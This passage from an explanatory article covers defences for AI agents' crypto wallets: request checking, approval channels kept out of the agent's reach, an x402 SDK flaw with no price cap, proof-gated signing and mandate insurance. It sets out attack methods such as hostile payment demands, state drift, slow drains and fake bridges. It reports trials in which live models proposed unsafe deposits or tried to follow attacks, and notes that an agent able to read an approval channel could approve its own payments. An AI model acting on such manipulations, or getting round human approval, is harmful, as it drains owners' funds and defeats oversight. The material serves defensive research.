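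Closure, a program that You and colleagues built to apply the definition, checks each request before the wallet signs it. In a test of 2,130 requests, it rejected all 1,680 that could lead to a transfer outside the mandate and accepted the other 450. Simulating the intended payment missed half of the unsafe requests, and 630 still passed when the simulation also checked for leftover approvals. The researchers wrote both Closure and most of the attacks, but a separate program that generated its own attack sequences also found no violation in the requests it tried that Closure had accepted.

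An address allowlist combined with a check of the displayed details and expiry date let through 265 unsafe requests. That number overstates the danger, because 55 broke the mandate by only a second or a tiny amount, and another 90 merely became valid too early. The more serious cases were 90 approvals like the coffee shop's and 30 pairs of signatures for the same payment. An agent might produce such a pair when it retries, and the payee could collect on both signatures.

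### Confirmation outside the agent's reach

An owner can allow payments above the usual limits if a person approves them. This works only if the agent can neither read the approval channel nor write to it. An agent that can read the channel may find the approval code and enter it, and one that can write to it may send the approval itself or change what the person sees. According to *I-HITL* (2026), Circle warns owners of its agent wallets never to give an agent unrestricted access to the inbox that receives their login codes.

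The approval screen should take the recipient and amount directly from the transaction, not from the agent's description of it. *Provable Authority* gives an example in which approval covers one exact payment. A company's agent can pay a routine $3,800 invoice from an established vendor without asking, but a $50,000 payment to a new vendor requires a payee check and approval from two people. Both approve a digest, a short code computed from the transaction's details, so changing the amount or the account would invalidate their approval. The approval doesn't change the agent's usual limits.

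Changes to the limits need similar protection, or a misled agent could raise its own cap. *AESP* requires a person to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions. Owners should set the ordinary limits high enough that approval requests don't become routine.

### The x402 client that had no price limit

x402 is an open standard that lets software pay for a service within an ordinary web request. When an agent requests weather data, for example, the server can reply with the status code 402, "Payment Required", and a list of payment options. Each option specifies an amount, a token and a recipient. The agent's software chooses one, signs the payment and repeats the request, without a person having to approve it.

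On October 22, 2026, the security company V12 reported that the standard x402 software had set no spending limit by default, according to The Hacker News' *Critical x402 SDK Flaw* (2026). The default client took the first payment option listed, whatever the price, so a hostile server could demand the wallet's entire balance of a supported token. The server could first take a small payment to learn the wallet's address, then use the address to look up the balance. This affected only agents that signed payments automatically and whose developers had not added a limit.

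The x402 Foundation, which maintains the software, had already fixed the flaw on August 18. The new versions cap each payment at $1 by default and accept only dollar-linked tokens that the software recognises. V12 found the flaw by reviewing the code and running local tests. Neither V12 nor the foundation has reported any attacks that used it.

Some agents may still lack the limit because the foundation did not describe the change as a security fix. The Hacker News found that two common sources of security warnings for developers listed nothing about the old versions as of October 23.

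Unlike the owner of a wallet that receives a strange token, an agent using x402 has asked for the service, but the server sets the price. The reply to a legitimate request can therefore be as dangerous as an unsolicited email. The $1 cap limits each charge, but an agent that makes 5,000 requests a day could still spend $5,000, so it also needs a budget.

Payment verification doesn't solve this problem. In x402, a service called a facilitator checks that a signed payment matches the merchant's terms, but a dishonest merchant can write terms that the buyer never wanted. In tests by You et al., the facilitator's checks accepted 690 of 780 unsafe payments when the merchant wrote the terms, and 120 when the terms came from the buyer's mandate.

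Sellers were at risk too. V12 found that one version of the facilitator could accept a token approval on Solana as a completed payment, although an approval moves no money. A seller's agent could then have delivered a service without being paid.

### Proof-gated signing

A simulation shows what a transaction would do at the moment of the check. Before the network executes the transaction, an attacker may move the market price or replace the code of a contract it uses. Bravish Ghosh, an independent researcher, calls this "state drift" and proposes a defence in *Proof-Gated Signing*. It works as follows:

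1. The agent proposes a transaction to a program called the guard, which alone has the signing key.
2. The guard runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and records its effects on the wallet's balances, approvals and contracts.
3. The guard checks these effects against the owner's policy. Direct payments may go only to listed payees, within their caps, and no untrusted address may keep an approval. There are also limits on losses from trading.
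4. The guard writes conditions for the real transaction, such as the least that the wallet must receive. A mathematical solver then proves that any outcome meeting these conditions also satisfies the policy.
5. The wallet, which is a smart contract, executes the transaction and checks the conditions in one step. If a condition fails, the wallet cancels everything.

The rule for trading losses is *L* ≤ *sV* + *f*, where *L* is the loss after subtracting legitimate payments, *V* is the value leaving the wallet apart from those payments, *s* is a percentage and *f* is a small fixed allowance. Ghosh used *s* = 3% and *f* = $25. An agent that exchanges $10,000 of USDC for WETH may therefore lose up to $325.

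Suppose the simulation shows that the wallet will receive WETH worth $9,970. The guard allows a 1% shortfall, so the wallet must receive at least about $9,870 worth at the same price. If another trader pushes up the price of WETH so far that the wallet would get only $9,500 worth, the wallet cancels the exchange. The solver also allows for errors of up to 0.5% in the prices used for the check.

Ghosh tested the method in 260 scripted scenarios, of which 140 were harmful:

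| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios passed | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy check | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Proof-gated signing | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

The ranking of the three methods depends on how many attacks use drift, meaning that the attacker changes something after the check. In the 50 harmful scenarios with drift, simulation missed every attack and the allowlist missed 40, while proof-gated signing let none of the attackers profit. In the other 90 harmful scenarios, the allowlist stopped every attack and the other two methods each stopped 81. The allowlist did well there partly because most of the attacks used unfamiliar contracts. It also refused a sixth of the harmless scenarios.

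Ghosh designed both the defence and the scenarios, and did not measure how often drift affects real transactions. The percentages therefore don't show how well any of these defences would work in practice. The results for each type of attack are more useful, because they show which check stopped it.

### The slow drain and the live models

All nine attacks that proof-gated signing failed to prevent were slow drains. The agent made 20 to 30 trades on an exchange run by the attacker, each losing about 1.8%, within the 3% limit. Without a defence, the attacker gained up to $10,800. A loss budget of $5,000 per session kept the gain to at most $4,760, but the attacker could start again in the next session.

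A smaller budget would reduce this loss but block more harmless transactions, because ordinary fees and price movements also count as losses. In a separate test of 200 harmless transactions over five sessions, the budget blocked nine.

Asking another language model to review transactions was less effective. Claude Opus 5.5 prevented 58% of the attacks in a smaller set of 60. Showing it the simulation helped it recognise a fake exchange but made it worse at spotting drift. Without the simulation, it approved two of five attacks that used an exchange whose code the attacker could replace, and it approved all five after seeing a clean simulation.

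Ghosh also ran 20 episodes in which live models operated a wallet. Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model each attempted ten tasks, six of which contained attacks. Both models ignored the fake invoice and a fake exchange. But both proposed depositing into a fake bridge, a service that supposedly moves tokens between blockchains, and the guard refused the deposit.

Haiku reported trying to follow two other attacks, but a separate safety filter blocked them before they reached the guard. The live trial therefore tested the guard against only one kind of attack. The models also knew they were using a test network, which may have made them more careful.

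The guard can't distinguish a genuine bridge from a fake one by its immediate effects, since both take tokens and return nothing right away, so the owner would have to list the genuine bridges. The guard checks only transactions, so it would need a tool like Closure for permits. Ghosh estimates the extra checks would cost between 10 cents and $3 per transaction on Ethereum, depending on fees.

### Insurance and past losses

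Hua and colleagues propose insurance that would pay compensation if an agent broke a promise. One such promise is a registered payment mandate, which lets the agent pay only approved merchants and caps each payment. The provider stores a digital fingerprint of the rule on a blockchain, so it can't quietly loosen the rule after a loss.

Hua and colleagues apply this mandate to both the Grok theft and Lobstar Wilde's gift. The verifier would only need to check the recipient and amount against the registered limits, regardless of how the thief had persuaded Grok. Neither agent had such a mandate, and to use one, their software would have had to record the payment details in a suitable form.

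Compensation would have been harder to arrange than a verdict. Only the user registered for a session can claim, and nobody at xAI ran Grok's wallet. Pash built and ran Lobstar Wilde himself, so he would have gained nothing from a payout out of his own deposit. The insurance makes more sense for a business that uses another company's agent.

Each promise also pays out only once per session. If a thief got the agent to make 40 forbidden payments in one session, the user would receive one payout. The payment mandate would not cover 40 permitted payments of $200, although the provider could register a separate promise about the total. If the owner controls the wallet, enforcing the same limits before signing is better than insuring against a breach, because the money never leaves the wallet.
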